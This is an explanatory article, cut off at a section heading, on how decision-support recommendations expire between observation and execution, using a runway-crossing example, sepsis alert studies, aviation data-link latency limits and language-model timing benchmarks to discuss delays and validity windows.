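# When machine recommendations expire: keeping decision support valid in fast-moving operations

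## What it means for a recommendation to expire

A decision-support system is a computer system that proposes actions to a person, who decides whether to carry them out. Air traffic controllers, clinicians and plant operators work with such systems. The proposals are based on measurements of a situation that keeps changing while the computer calculates and the person reads and decides. An action that was sound when the system selected it can therefore be unsound when the person begins it, even if the data were accurate and the calculation was correct.

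### The basic terms

A *recommendation* is an action that a machine proposes and a person accepts, changes or rejects. Three moments matter for each recommendation. The *observation time* is when sensors or people measured the data used to produce the recommendation. The *selection time* is when the system chooses the action. The *execution time* is when someone begins to carry out the action.

The *acceptability condition* is a yes-or-no test of whether the state of the world allows an action. An *expired recommendation* met this condition when it was selected but no longer meets it when it is executed. An acceptable action doesn't have to be the best one, so a route can stay acceptable after a faster one opens up. Someone also has to write the condition down, and a written test rarely covers everything that matters.

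In an invented example used throughout, a decision-support system advises a ground controller, the person who directs traffic on an airport's surface, to let a vehicle cross a runway. The next aircraft is 120 s away at the time of observation. The crossing takes 25 s, and the runway must be clear 30 s before the aircraft arrives. The acceptability condition is therefore that the aircraft is at least 25 + 30 = 55 s away when the vehicle starts to move. This condition holds for 120 − 55 = 65 s after the observation.

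A vehicle that starts after 50 s clears the runway with the aircraft still 45 s out, which is fine. One that starts after 80 s clears it with the aircraft 15 s out, half the required buffer. The advice is identical in both cases and so is the arithmetic behind it. (All this assumes that the estimate of 120 s was right. If the aircraft was really 100 s away, the vehicle had 45 s.)

The 65 s run from the observation, not from when the advice appears on the controller's screen. If the runway system needs 10 s to produce its advice, the controller and driver have 55 s left between them. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) uses the same starting point for computer systems that adjust themselves while running, in which a language model must approve each proposed action first. It measures an approval's age from when the data were acquired, so the age includes every delay up to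 the action.

Age at execution is the time from observation to selection plus the time from selection to execution. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) bases its account of decisions by language models on this split. In its example, someone asks an assistant at 13:05 for a restaurant at 20:30, and the assistant picks the best-rated place within walking distance. At 18:40 the grid operator announces emergency works that will cut power to that district from 19:50. Better data at 13:05 would not have helped, because the news did not yet exist. The paper uses *evidence freshness* to mean how current the system's information was when it made the choice, and *action validity* to mean how sound the choice is when someone acts on it. Faster sensors and more frequent updates improve evidence freshness but do not affect what happens between selection and execution.

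They also mark a revision deadline, the last moment at which anyone can still change the decision. It falls at or before the execution time, and news that arrives after it is too late to affect that decision. For the runway vehicle, the deadline is roughly when it passes the stop line.

### Four cases

Testing the same action at selection time and again at execution time gives four possible results.

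| Case | At selection time | At execution time | In the runway example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still good | Acceptable | Acceptable | The vehicle starts 50 s after the observation |
| Expired | Acceptable | Unacceptable | The vehicle starts 80 s after the observation |
| Wrong from the start | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | The aircraft is really 50 s away, but the system misreads its position and advises crossing |
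| Missed opportunity | Unacceptable | Acceptable | An aircraft 40 s away rules out a crossing, then breaks off its landing while the vehicle is still waiting |

Expired advice and advice that was wrong from the start can lead to the same accident, but they need different fixes. A better model or sensor may prevent the misread position, but it won't help with the vehicle that starts at 80 s. That case requires a faster response, a time limit or another look at the runway.

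A missed opportunity wastes time but does not directly endanger anyone. Usually the system has considered the crossing and ruled it out, so there is no recommendation to cross. Shraga and colleagues therefore treat such recoveries separately from unsafe approvals. Occasionally a system does issue a bad recommendation that turns out right because the response was slow. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026), a test of language models that make decisions on changing data, labels an outdated wrong answer "lucky" if it happens to fit the new situation.

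The table classifies advice by the real state of the world at each moment, not by the system's data about it. Suppose the runway system took 70 s to choose its action, and the crossing was acceptable at observation time but unacceptable by selection time. The table puts this advice under "wrong from the start", although delay alone caused the error. Lin and Wang instead judge each answer against the state it was computed from, so they would count this one as stale. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which starting point the researchers used.

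### Why accuracy at selection time cannot reveal expiry

Evaluators usually compare each of a decision-support system's recommendations with the right answer for the situation the system was given. This method scores the first two rows of the table as correct and can't distinguish between them, because it doesn't take execution time into account.

Two systems can be equally accurate when they select recommendations but differ in how many of those recommendations expire before someone acts on them. Suppose one system issues 100 recommendations. Eighty are acceptable both at selection and at the time of action, 12 are acceptable at selection but expire, 5 are unacceptable at both times, and 3 are unacceptable at selection but acceptable by the time someone acts. A second system also issues 100 recommendations, of which 92 are acceptable at both times and 8 are unacceptable at both. Both systems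 are 92% accurate at selection, but none of the second system's recommendations expire.

To find the difference, an evaluator must keep the action fixed and apply the same test to the later state. Shraga and colleagues do this with recorded runs of five simulated systems, and their definition of the expiry rate applies directly to the example. The rate is the share of approved actions, acceptable when checked, that are unacceptable when used. For the first system, that is 12 of 92, or 13%. Two other figures are easy to confuse with it. The share of all approved actions that are unacceptable when used, 17 of 100, combines expiry with bad judgment. The share whose verdict changes in either direction, 15 of 100, combines expiry with recovery. Shraga and colleagues report all three separately and found some expiry in all five simulators.

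Merimi and colleagues isolated the effect in an experiment. They generated fictional decisions in which the first choice was always right at the time, then published news that overturned some of them before the action was due. In one set, the first choice remained right in 27 of 75 decisions, and three language models that received no later news each scored exactly that proportion, 36.0%. In another set, it remained right in half of the 128 decisions, and three models without news scored 50.0%. The differences between the models disappeared because skill in making the first choice could not supply the missing news. This result follows almost by arithmetic from the design. It confirms the logic but does not show how often real decisions are overturned, because the researchers set that proportion.

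Expired advice can be just as damaging in a system that updates its advice continually. Lin and Wang tested models in eight scripted scenarios, including a support call in which the recorder must pause while a customer reads out card details. The application applies each answer until a newer one arrives. They measured in-force accuracy, the share of time that the applied answer is right. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, run at its lowest reasoning setting, gave the right answer for the state it was shown in 1,438 of 1,440 evaluations (99.9%), but it typically took 2.35 s to respond. Its in-force accuracy averaged 49.5% across speeds from one update every half second to one every 8 s, and outdated answers accounted for nearly all of the loss. Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, had an accuracy of only 62.4% when timing was ignored, but it responded in 0.23 s and its in-force accuracy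 averaged 58.5%.

The order of the two models depends on how fast the world moves. At one update every 8 s, Astra had the highest in-force accuracy of the six main model settings, at 87.5%. For a system that is always right but late, Lin and Wang give the relation exactly:

share of time correct = 1 − (K × L) / T

Here T is the length of the episode, L is the delay before each answer takes effect, and K is the number of stretches over which the right answer stays the same. The formula holds when L is shorter than every stretch. With a delay of 2 s in an episode of 120 s, it gives 83% for ten stretches and 50% for thirty. The system's judgment is perfect and its speed is the same in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from its surroundings changing more often.

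These scenarios are synthetic, and the researchers chose the range of update speeds, so the gap between 99.9% and 49.5% can't be assumed to hold in any working system. In-force accuracy also doesn't suit an action that a person takes once, such as sending a vehicle across a runway. Lin and Wang say that such actions need an evaluation tied to the event, and for those the expiry rate is the better measure.

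### The gap between check and use

Computer scientists call the underlying problem "time of check to time of use". MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, describes a program that checks the state of a resource before using it, although the state can change in between and invalidate the check. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, trace the idea to reports from 1976 and 1978. Most of that literature is about security, but ordinary delay can cause the same failure, as it did in an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), several copies of a program were updating the address records of a database service. Each copy checked once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy ran unusually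 slowly. Its check was correct when made, but by the time it reached the service's main regional address, another copy had installed a much newer plan, which the slow copy overwrote with its old one. A clean-up step then deleted the old plan and left the address record empty, and for almost three hours customers could not open new connections to the service in that region. Programmers can sometimes prevent this failure by locking the resource until they have finished with it, but a controller cannot hold an approaching aircraft in place.

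### What makes a decision time-critical

Advice can expire over any length of time. *Algorithmic recourse* is advice to someone an automated system has turned down, for a loan for example, about what to change to succeed next time. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) considers the advice to get a degree, which takes years to follow. By the time the applicant graduates, the requirements may have changed. If so, the advice has expired, even though the situation is not urgent and the applicant can ask again every term.

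A decision is time-critical when delay worsens the outcome and the state of the world changes on the same time scale as the person's response.

Delay can reduce an action's value in several ways. With a hard deadline, the action keeps its full value until the deadline and has none afterwards. More often the value declines gradually, or declines for a while and then drops. The runway crossing follows this last pattern, since each second of waiting holds up the vehicle a little, and after 65 s the crossing is not allowed. Even short lags can slow people down. Lin and Wang cite a 2021 experiment by Olguín Muñoz and colleagues in which people following step-by-step instructions worked 12% slower when the instructions lagged by 1.65 s, and 26% slower when they lagged by 3 s.

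The second requirement concerns how long a person takes to respond relative to how quickly the situation changes. A 20 s response matters little when the situation changes over days, but it takes up nearly a third of the runway vehicle's 65 s. People under time pressure may also act before the recommendation appears. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment with written-out medical emergencies, in which the recommendation appeared on the display at the end of a voiceover. In 103 of the 306 instances where the display was due to show a correct recommendation, the participant had already answered and moved on. Those recommendations came too late to be used, but they had not expired, because nothing in the cases had changed. The proportion may well be different with real patients on a ward.

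When events move as fast as the responses to them, the precaution of asking the system again uses up time needed to act. A second recommendation that takes 20 s to arrive and read might be better founded than the first, but it would leave the driver 20 s less to act on it.

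## The delay between observation and action

The vehicle in the runway example has to start moving within 65 s of the observation. In an uninterrupted crossing, getting the data to the software and choosing an action might take 6 s. Noticing the advice, thinking about it, giving an instruction by radio and getting the vehicle to move might take another 28 s:

| Step | Time taken | Age at the end of the step |
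|---|---|---|
| The position data reach the advice software | 4 s | 4 s |
| The software chooses an action and displays it | 2 s | 6 s |
| The controller notices the advice | 5 s | 11 s |
| The controller considers it | 12 s | 23 s |
| The controller radios the instruction and the driver reads it back | 6 s | 29 s |
| The driver reacts and the vehicle starts to move | 5 s | 34 s |

The vehicle starts at 34 s, when the aircraft is 86 s away, and clears the runway with the aircraft still 61 s out. The advice had another 31 s to run. (The table leaves out the 25 s spent crossing, because the acceptability condition already allows for them.)

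Now suppose a pilot calls with a problem just as the controller is about to give the instruction, and the call takes 35 s. The vehicle moves at 69 s and clears the runway when the aircraft is 26 s away, which is 4 s short of the required buffer. Nobody misjudged the runway, and every other step took its usual time.

### What happens in each step

If a sensor reports every 4 s, its latest measurement can already be 4 s old when the software begins calculating, and transmission adds to that delay. The calculation then takes additional time, which varies with the difficulty of the case.

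How soon someone notices a message depends on where they are looking and how the message reaches them. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* describes a hospital that sent alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, first to a telephone service and later to nurses' mobile phones. The time from triage to diagnosis fell after each change. The hospital was also improving other parts of its sepsis care, so the changes to the alerts may not explain the whole reduction.

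The time spent considering the advice includes any checking, such as looking out of the tower window. In aviation, giving the order then takes at least two transmissions, because the receiver repeats the instruction so the controller can check for mistakes. The 6 s in the table applies only if the driver repeats the instruction correctly the first time and nobody else is using the frequency.

### Why the age runs from the observation

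If the 65 s timer started when the advice appeared on the screen, which is when the controller can first act on it, the timer would still be running after the advice had expired. In the interrupted crossing, it would read 63 s as the vehicle moved off, showing 2 s left even though the advice had expired 4 s earlier.

The delay before the advice appears usually varies, so the time of measurement has to stay attached to the data through every later step. If the delay were always 6 s, the designer could shorten the limit to 59 s instead.

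Timing records need the same care. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated airport and airspace for testing software that warns pilots and controllers of conflicts. All parts of the simulation share one clock. The log records when someone transmits a radio message and when the transcript is ready, when a camera finishes taking a frame and when the software has found the objects in it, and when the aircraft's position data arrive and leave processing. It also records when all the inputs for a decision are available, when the software decides, and when the first sound of a spoken warning goes out.

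The researchers measure the camera delay from the end of the exposure, which is the observation time. They measure the delay for position data from when the data arrive, so it excludes transmission time. They measure the decision delay from when all the required inputs are ready, so a decision module could score very well even if it waited several seconds for a transcript. To capture the whole delay, they also measure the time from the start of the conflict to the first sound of the warning.

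In tests that ran each type of runway conflict ten times with varying visibility and radio noise, the warning came an average of 7.66 s after the conflict window opened. Speech recognition took 5.88 s, finding objects in the camera image 0.415 s, and producing the spoken warning 0.9 s. These times don't add up to the total because some steps overlap and the measurements start at different events. Speech recognition is probably the best place to look for savings, since a camera system twice as fast would save only about 0.2 s.

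Garib and colleagues did not try to make the assistant fast, so 7.66 s is a baseline that this kind of software could improve on. They report only averages, and their log ends when the warning starts to sound, so it leaves out the time a person needs to hear the warning, understand it and act on it.

### How fast the software can be

*Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) reports a response time of roughly 4 s in flight simulations, but this figure also excludes the human part of the delay. The paper describes software for an aircraft that loses all engine power. The software plans a glide to a landing site, works out how nearby aircraft should move out of the way, and sends them the advice. The researchers tested it on more than 900 simulated forced landings among recorded traffic from the Washington, D.C., area.

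In one case, the software directed one aircraft to descend for a while and another to go to a holding point. The response took about 4 s, with route planning, communication and the search for advice each taking on the order of a second. The slowest response in the tests took 5.7 s. Both figures include 1 s for sending data there and back, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

The simulation did account for its own delay. No aircraft could start an advised maneuver until the time for planning, communication and calculation had passed, so the software did not propose actions that were already too late when they arrived. But the simulated aircraft then followed the advice without anyone reading or accepting it. (Pilots' response times to collision advisories come up in a later section.)

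That omission matters little in most of these cases. In 93.5% of them, the advised maneuver began at least 35 s before the predicted conflict. That threshold comes from an industry standard for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. In the tightest case, the maneuver began 7.7 s before the predicted conflict, so a pilot who took 5 s just to notice the message would have had under 3 s left.

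### Predicting how long a person will take

Engineers can time software by running it again, but timing people requires participants, equipment and realistic tasks, which makes it attractive to predict their response times from a screen's design. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, made such predictions for a simulated nuclear control room. Students and experienced operators followed printed procedures, using a mouse to find the right reading on a crowded display and check it.

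The model predicts the time for each step from three features of the screen:

time = K₁ × (1 + M) / S + a + b × log₂(D/50 + 1) + K₂ × M + α × M / S

S is the target's share of the visible items, so it is 1/13 when the screen shows 13 items. M is the share of item pairs with similar names, and D is the distance the cursor travels, in pixels. The first term represents visual search, and the two terms with a and b represent mouse movement. K₂ × M is the time to tell similar items apart, and the last term adds time when the target is both hard to spot and easy to confuse. The researchers fitted the constants separately for students and operators and for three classes of task.

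They fitted the model on 70% of the trials and tested it on the other 30%. Its predictions of the average time per step were off by 3.17 s on average. The correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.664, which corresponds to about 44% of the variation between steps. Since the test trials came from the same experiment, these results are weak evidence of how the model would do in another control room.

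An average error of about 3 s would be tolerable on the runway, where an ordinary crossing has 31 s to spare, but some errors were much larger. In the full dataset, the model's predictions were off by more than 5 s for 14 of 69 step averages. On one step, operators took 25.5 s when the model predicted 17.5 s. Xiao and colleagues suspect that people hesitate, search again or double-check during such steps, none of which the formula represents.

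The breakdown into components looks less reliable than the total. For a hard step with average features, the constants fitted to experienced operators give about 12 s, including about 10.5 s for the mouse terms. Moving a cursor 800 pixels doesn't take 10 s. The paper says that these terms aren't meant to isolate hand movement, and they probably include time spent thinking and searching. A designer could therefore use the model to compare two screens, but should be wary of concluding that shorter mouse movements would save 10 s.

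A bigger problem for studying expiry is that the dataset contains only successful trials, and the researchers removed 19 of the 567 as outliers before fitting the model because lapses, interruptions or logging faults can produce extreme times. This is reasonable for studying screen layout, but it would also exclude the controller's 35 s interruption, the one event in the runway example that makes the advice expire.

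### Why slow cases matter more than the median

Suppose that 90 of 100 crossings go smoothly and start at 34 s, while interruptions delay the other ten until 69 s. The median is 34 s and the mean is 37.5 s. Both are far below the 65 s expiry limit, but ten vehicles still cross on expired advice.

If a new computer eliminated the 2 s calculation, the median would drop to 32 s. The interrupted crossings would start at 67 s, and all ten would still be too late. Halving the number of interruptions would prevent five of the ten late crossings but leave the median unchanged.

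Software also has slow cases. In simulations by Tekaslan and colleagues, route planning took 0.455 s on average and 4 s at worst, almost nine times as long. A limit based on the average would fail in the most complicated cases, where a late answer may also do the most harm.

Timing each step separately doesn't show how often the total delay is long. The average times of successive steps add up to the average total, but their slowest times can't be combined in the same way. Slow steps would rarely all coincide if they were independent, but they tend to occur together because a busy controller notices advice later, takes longer to consider it and has to wait for a gap on the radio. Evaluators therefore need the distribution of the complete delay, including interrupted and abandoned cases, and the share of cases in which the delay runs past the point of expiry.

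Hospital data show how much a median can hide. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* compares 176 patients screened with a new score, which triggered sepsis alerts, with 303 patients under standard care. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 45 min with the score and 50 min without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 79.5% of patients in the first group received antibiotics within an hour, against 61.4% in the second. Someone looking only at the medians would conclude that the score had changed very little. (Deaths within 28 days did not differ significantly, so earlier treatment did not translate into a measurable survival benefit here.)

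### How quickly clinicians act on alerts

The best-known field evidence on delay after an alert comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network use to check electronic health records for signs of sepsis. The main study (Adams et al., 2022) is now more informative about clinicians than about current technology.

The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within 3 h than when the alert went unaddressed. Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, reports that antibiotics started 1.85 h sooner with TREWS, a result it credits to Henry and colleagues.

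The mortality figure does not isolate the effect of responding quickly, because patients were not randomly assigned to a prompt or late response. The clinicians' behavior determined the groups, and whatever made them respond promptly may also have affected survival. A well-staffed ward, for example, can answer alerts sooner and also give better care in other ways. Clinicians may also leave an alert unanswered because the patient has an unusual illness that is harder to recognize and treat. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records.

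There is randomized evidence on a related question, whether alerts lead to faster treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, of which only three examined patient outcomes or treatment. One was the TREWS study, and another was a trial at a single hospital in Thailand that randomized groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. At 3 h, the gap was about 5.5 percentage points.

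This trial gives better grounds for thinking that alerts speed up treatment. It compared having an alert with not having one, so it didn't measure the consequences of responding slowly to an alert. It also measured time from the patient's arrival, so a shorter total could reflect earlier detection, quicker noticing or faster prescribing. To find out which, a hospital would have to record separate times for the measurements, the alert, the first response and the first dose.

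### Advising early or waiting for better information

Some of the delay is a choice. A system can advise immediately using the data it has or wait for another measurement, and a person can act now or keep reading. Waiting may lead to a better action, but it also delays that action.

Horvitz and Barry (2013) describe how to weigh the value of more information against the harm from delay in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, which dates from 1995. They were designing displays for NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If an engine developed a fault during a burn, the engineers had to decide whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel. Continuing could destroy the engine or even the Shuttle, while stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. The screens held far more data than anyone could read in the time available.

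Their method gives each outcome a value that depends on the true state of the engine, the action and the time at which the action starts. The expected value of an action at time *t* is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each state. The net value of showing an extra piece of information is then:

net value = expected value of the action chosen with it, at the later time − expected value of the action chosen without it, at the earlier time

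The computer already has all the sensor data and uses it to calculate both expected values. It still has to work out whether the extra information would change the engineer's mind and how long the engineer would take to read it.

In an invented example, stopping the burn immediately is worth 90 points on the full evidence, and continuing it is worth 10. The main display alone would lead the engineer to continue. A further chart would reveal the problem, but it takes 5 s to read, and each second of delay reduces the value of stopping by 4 points. Showing the chart leads to an action worth 90 − 20 = 70 points instead of 10, a net gain of 60. If the main display alone would have led the engineer to stop, showing the chart would leave the decision unchanged and reduce its value by 20 points.

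Accurate, relevant information can make a decision worse if the person would have done the right thing without it, because reading it delays the action. Horvitz and Barry modeled this reading time. The same comparison applies to waiting for a new measurement, except that nobody knows beforehand what the measurement will show. The system has to average over the possible results, and many of them may leave the advice unchanged.

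The method also requires someone to specify how fast the outcome worsens with delay. On the runway, the loss stays small until 65 s and then rises suddenly. A controller who finishes thinking at 23 s still needs 11 s for the radio call and the driver's reaction. The controller could wait another 20 s for a better estimate of the aircraft's position, and the vehicle would start at 54 s. After the 35 s interruption, the same controller has no time to wait.

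The forced-landing simulations involved a similar choice within the software. Tekaslan and colleagues compared a 1 s limit on the search for advice with a 15 s limit. The longer search found better solutions for some aircraft, while the shorter one more often diverted an aircraft when a detour would have been less disruptive. The overall improvement was modest, too small to justify making an aircraft without engine power wait up to 14 s longer, and the researchers kept the 1 s limit.

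Medical emergencies make the choice harder because information arrives gradually while people are already deciding. The experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* involved 35 medical providers from six US health systems, many of whom moved on before the advice appeared. Each provider judged whether the injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The researchers based the cases on past patients and chose ones that were difficult to judge. A recorded voice read out the findings for about 90 s, and participants then had 30 s to finish answering.

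Each participant handled three cases without AI support. In another three, a display summarized the findings as the voice read them out. In the remaining six, the display also gave recommendations at the end, and the researchers had deliberately made a quarter of these wrong. After excluding one participant because of technical problems, they analyzed 816 decisions.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone made no significant difference. Neither form of support changed how long people took to decide.

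It's less clear that following the recommendations caused the improvement. When participants settled on an answer while the voice was still speaking, before any recommendation appeared, 64% of their answers were correct in the cases with recommendations and 56% in those without support. For answers settled later, the figures were 68% and 55%. In 15 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing it. In another 29, they gave a correct first answer after seeing it. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions with correct and incorrect recommendations. They suggest that the advice often worked as a prompt to reconsider, since most people had already made a first decision.

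They argue from these timings that emergency systems face an accuracy-time trade-off. In about half of all decisions, participants gave their first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs but before the examination findings. Advice at that point could stop a team from preparing an unnecessary transfusion, but it would rest on less information. Later advice would probably be more accurate but less likely to change what the team does.

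This reading is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every recommendation came at the same point in the case. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, which the paper cites, people under time pressure who saw advice before making an initial decision responded faster than those who saw it afterward, with similar accuracy. The participants in that experiment were not medical experts.

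The researchers also propose an option between advising early and staying silent. While a team waits for a brain scan, for example, the system could show how likely the result is to change the recommendation, how long it will take and how the patient's condition may develop in the meantime. Horvitz and Barry's calculation uses much the same quantities, but here the clinician would weigh them.

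## Estimating how long a recommendation stays valid

The *validity window* of a recommendation is the period during which people can expect it to remain acceptable. In the runway example, the window is 65 s from the observation, which a single subtraction gives because the only threat is an aircraft approaching at a known speed. Most recommendations can fail in more than one way, and nobody can predict when each failure will happen, so designers have to estimate the window. They can set a fixed limit, or assume that the world changes at a constant average rate and calculate the probability that the recommendation still holds. If a system can measure how far the current state is from the point where the recommendation fails, they can also divide that distance by the speed at which the state has been moving.

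### Fixed limits

A fixed limit needs only a clock and a starting time. In the United States, a pilot leaving an airport that has no working control tower may receive a clearance with a *void time*, and the clearance lapses if the aircraft is not airborne by then. Under *Departure Procedures*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, controllers use void times to separate departures from other traffic or to regulate the flow. The limit has to be a time because the controller can't tell when an aircraft takes off from such an airport, according to *Is Busting a Void Time A BIG Deal?*, an article for pilots in *Flying* magazine. Without a limit, the controller would have to keep airspace free for an aircraft that might appear at any moment.

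A controller who gives the void time as a time of day must also give the pilot a time check so that both use the same clock, but this isn't required when the controller gives a number of minutes. The clearance lapses at the void time. Pilots who have not taken off by then must tell controllers their intentions within 30 min, a limit that is easy to misread as extra time to take off.

Some windows also have an opening time. A *release time* is the earliest time an aircraft may depart. When a traffic management program assigns a departure time, towers plan for the flight to leave within 5 min of it. Under the stricter "call for release" procedure, the aircraft must be airborne between 2 min before and 1 min after the assigned time.

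Text messages from controllers to aircraft have an age limit because the network sometimes delivers them late. *CPDLC Uplink Message Latency Monitor Function* (2018), a bulletin from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, describes how flights over the North Atlantic check for late messages sent by controller-pilot data-link communications (CPDLC). When an aircraft enters a control area, controllers send it a maximum delay in seconds. The pilot enters the number, or the aircraft's electronics set it automatically, and the aircraft then checks the time stamp of each incoming message. The most serious error this check should prevent is a pilot carrying out a clearance that is no longer valid.

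Aircraft differ in how they handle a late message. Airbus aircraft reject it, send the controller an error message and never show it to the pilot. Boeing aircraft display it marked as late. The pilot must then call the controller by voice and not act on the message until the controller has clarified it. Some aircraft have a faulty version of the monitor or none at all, and controllers can't tailor the limit to each type, so they send the limit to every connected aircraft.

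The limit is 300 s over the North Atlantic and in the oceanic airspace controlled from Auckland. *FANS1/A CPDLC Latency Timer Value* (2021), a paper by New Zealand's air traffic control provider, Airways New Zealand, explains how planners chose this value. The safety standard gave 210 s for operations with demanding communication requirements and 370 s for less demanding ones. By 2017 the reason for basing these limits on a round-trip calculation was unknown, and planners worried that too low a value would add to the workload of controllers and crews. Ground systems had also begun to resend undelivered messages automatically, and a 210 s limit might have made this useless. The planners decided to try 300 s, the lowest value they expected not to interfere with the resending. ICAO's *NZZO Latency Monitor Implementation* (2022) reports no significant issues after four years of use in the Auckland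 airspace, though this is the operator's own assessment.

So the 300 s reflect how the network behaves, not how long a clearance stays safe, which may be much less when traffic is close. The planners did consider that other procedures and automation already deal with some late messages. The monitor also tests a message only on arrival, so a clearance that arrives after 20 s passes however long the pilot then takes to act on it.

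In European train control, a *movement authority* allows a train to run to a specific location and consists of sections. According to the *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) from ERA, the European Union's railway agency, a section can have a timer. When the timer reaches a value that the trackside equipment defines, the train loses that section and its authority shortens accordingly, though the driver may still have permission to continue to a nearer point. A decision-support system could likewise let the later steps of a long plan expire while the earlier ones remain usable.

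The trains also have a limit on radio silence, set by each country. According to ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of the driver's handbook, if a train receives nothing from the radio control center for longer than this limit outside known gaps in coverage, the equipment forces a stop, applies the ordinary brakes or does nothing, depending on the national setting. Unlike the section timer, this limit guards against a train missing a change to its authority while out of contact.

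Fixed limits are easy to check and explain, but they work well only if conditions vary little or the designer can accept a limit set for the worst case. Suppose an airport lets controllers use any crossing recommendation for 40 s after the observation. The ordinary crossing, which starts at 34 s, passes. But if the aircraft is only 80 s away at the observation, the advice lasts 80 − 55 = 25 s, and a vehicle that starts crossing at 34 s passes the check even though the advice has expired. If the aircraft is 200 s away, the advice lasts 145 s, but the 40 s limit blocks a safe crossing at 69 s. Lowering the limit to 25 s would block the dangerous crossing but also every ordinary one.

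### A constant rate of change

Many of the events that void a recommendation give no warning, so there is no countdown to measure. Merimi and colleagues treat such an event as equally likely in every second. Let λ be the rate at which a fact that still holds stops holding, and divide an age of τ seconds into *n* short steps. The fact survives one step with a probability of about 1 − λτ/n, and it survives all of them with a probability of about (1 − λτ/n)ⁿ. As the steps become shorter, this expression approaches an exponential:

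probability that the fact still holds = exp(−λ × age)

Suppose that other events, such as a second vehicle driving onto the runway, could also void the runway advice, and that they occur at a rate of 0.002 per second, or once every 500 s on average. The probability that none occurs is exp(−0.068) = 0.93 over 34 s and exp(−0.138) = 0.87 over 69 s. Starting to cross at 69 s would still be unsafe, because the approaching aircraft rules out the crossing from 65 s. The probability that the advice is still valid therefore follows the exponential up to 65 s and is zero after that.

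To get a window from this formula, a designer chooses the lowest acceptable probability *p* that the advice still holds, and solves for the age:

window = −ln(p) / λ

At a rate of 0.002 per second, the probability that a recommendation is still valid is 90% after 53 s, 95% after 26 s and 99% after 5 s. An ordinary crossing at 34 s therefore meets the 90% standard but not the 95% one. No crossing could meet the 99% standard, because the advice is already 6 s old when it appears.

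#### Why fresh data cannot remove the later risk

The delays before and after selection add up to the age at execution, so the probability splits into two factors:

probability = exp(−λ × time before selection) × exp(−λ × time after selection)

In the ordinary crossing these times are 6 s and 28 s, which gives a probability of 0.988 × 0.946 = 0.934. If the sensors and software took no time, the factor for the time before selection would rise to 1 and the probability would rise to 0.946, an upper bound that Merimi and colleagues call the *freshness ceiling*. Halving the 28 s that the controller and driver take would raise the probability more, to 0.961.

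Their argument assumes that the task fixes the delay after selection, as an evening restaurant booking does. Then only news that arrives between selection and the revision deadline can help.

#### Several facts at once

A recommendation usually depends on more than one fact. If the facts change independently and all of them have to hold, their probabilities multiply and their rates add:

probability that all still hold = exp(−age × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ))

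Rare changes add up. Ten facts that each change once every 5,000 s on average have a combined rate of 0.002 per second, the same as one fact that changes every 500 s. If the designer knew of only five, the estimated probability that the recommendation is still valid after 34 s would be 0.97 instead of 0.93. Dependencies are easy to miss. In the example by Merimi and colleagues, the choice of restaurant depended on an electrical substation that nobody had mentioned.

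The estimate also relies on the strong assumption that facts change independently. A power failure can change several facts at once, and adding their separate rates counts that failure several times, so the estimated validity period is too short. Leaving out a fact that the recommendation depends on has the opposite effect.

#### Where a constant rate fails

Estimates of λ usually come from few events. Six events in 3,000 s would give a best estimate of 0.002 per second, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0007 to 0.0044. The probability that a recommendation stays valid for 34 s could then be anywhere from 0.98 to 0.86.

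Changes also come in bursts, as Merimi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the runway is busy half the time, with 0.0038 changes per second, and quiet the other half, with 0.0002. The average is still 0.002, which gives a 0.87 probability of no change during a 69 s delay, but in a busy period the probability is 0.77. Controllers are also most likely to be interrupted in busy periods, so the average is most misleading when delays are longest.

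The formula also treats the first change as final. A second vehicle could enter the runway at 10 s and leave at 20 s, making the crossing acceptable again before 34 s. Simulations by Shraga and colleagues suggest that such reversals can be common. In two of their five systems, rechecking the same action after one step gave a different verdict in almost 48% of cases, and rechecking it after eight steps gave a similar figure. If verdicts had changed at that rate and never changed back, more than 99% would have been different after eight steps.

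The experiments by Merimi and colleagues don't test whether the exponential fits real events. The argument for the ceiling is sound under its assumptions, but the ceiling it gives is only as accurate as the estimate of λ.

### Margin divided by recent movement

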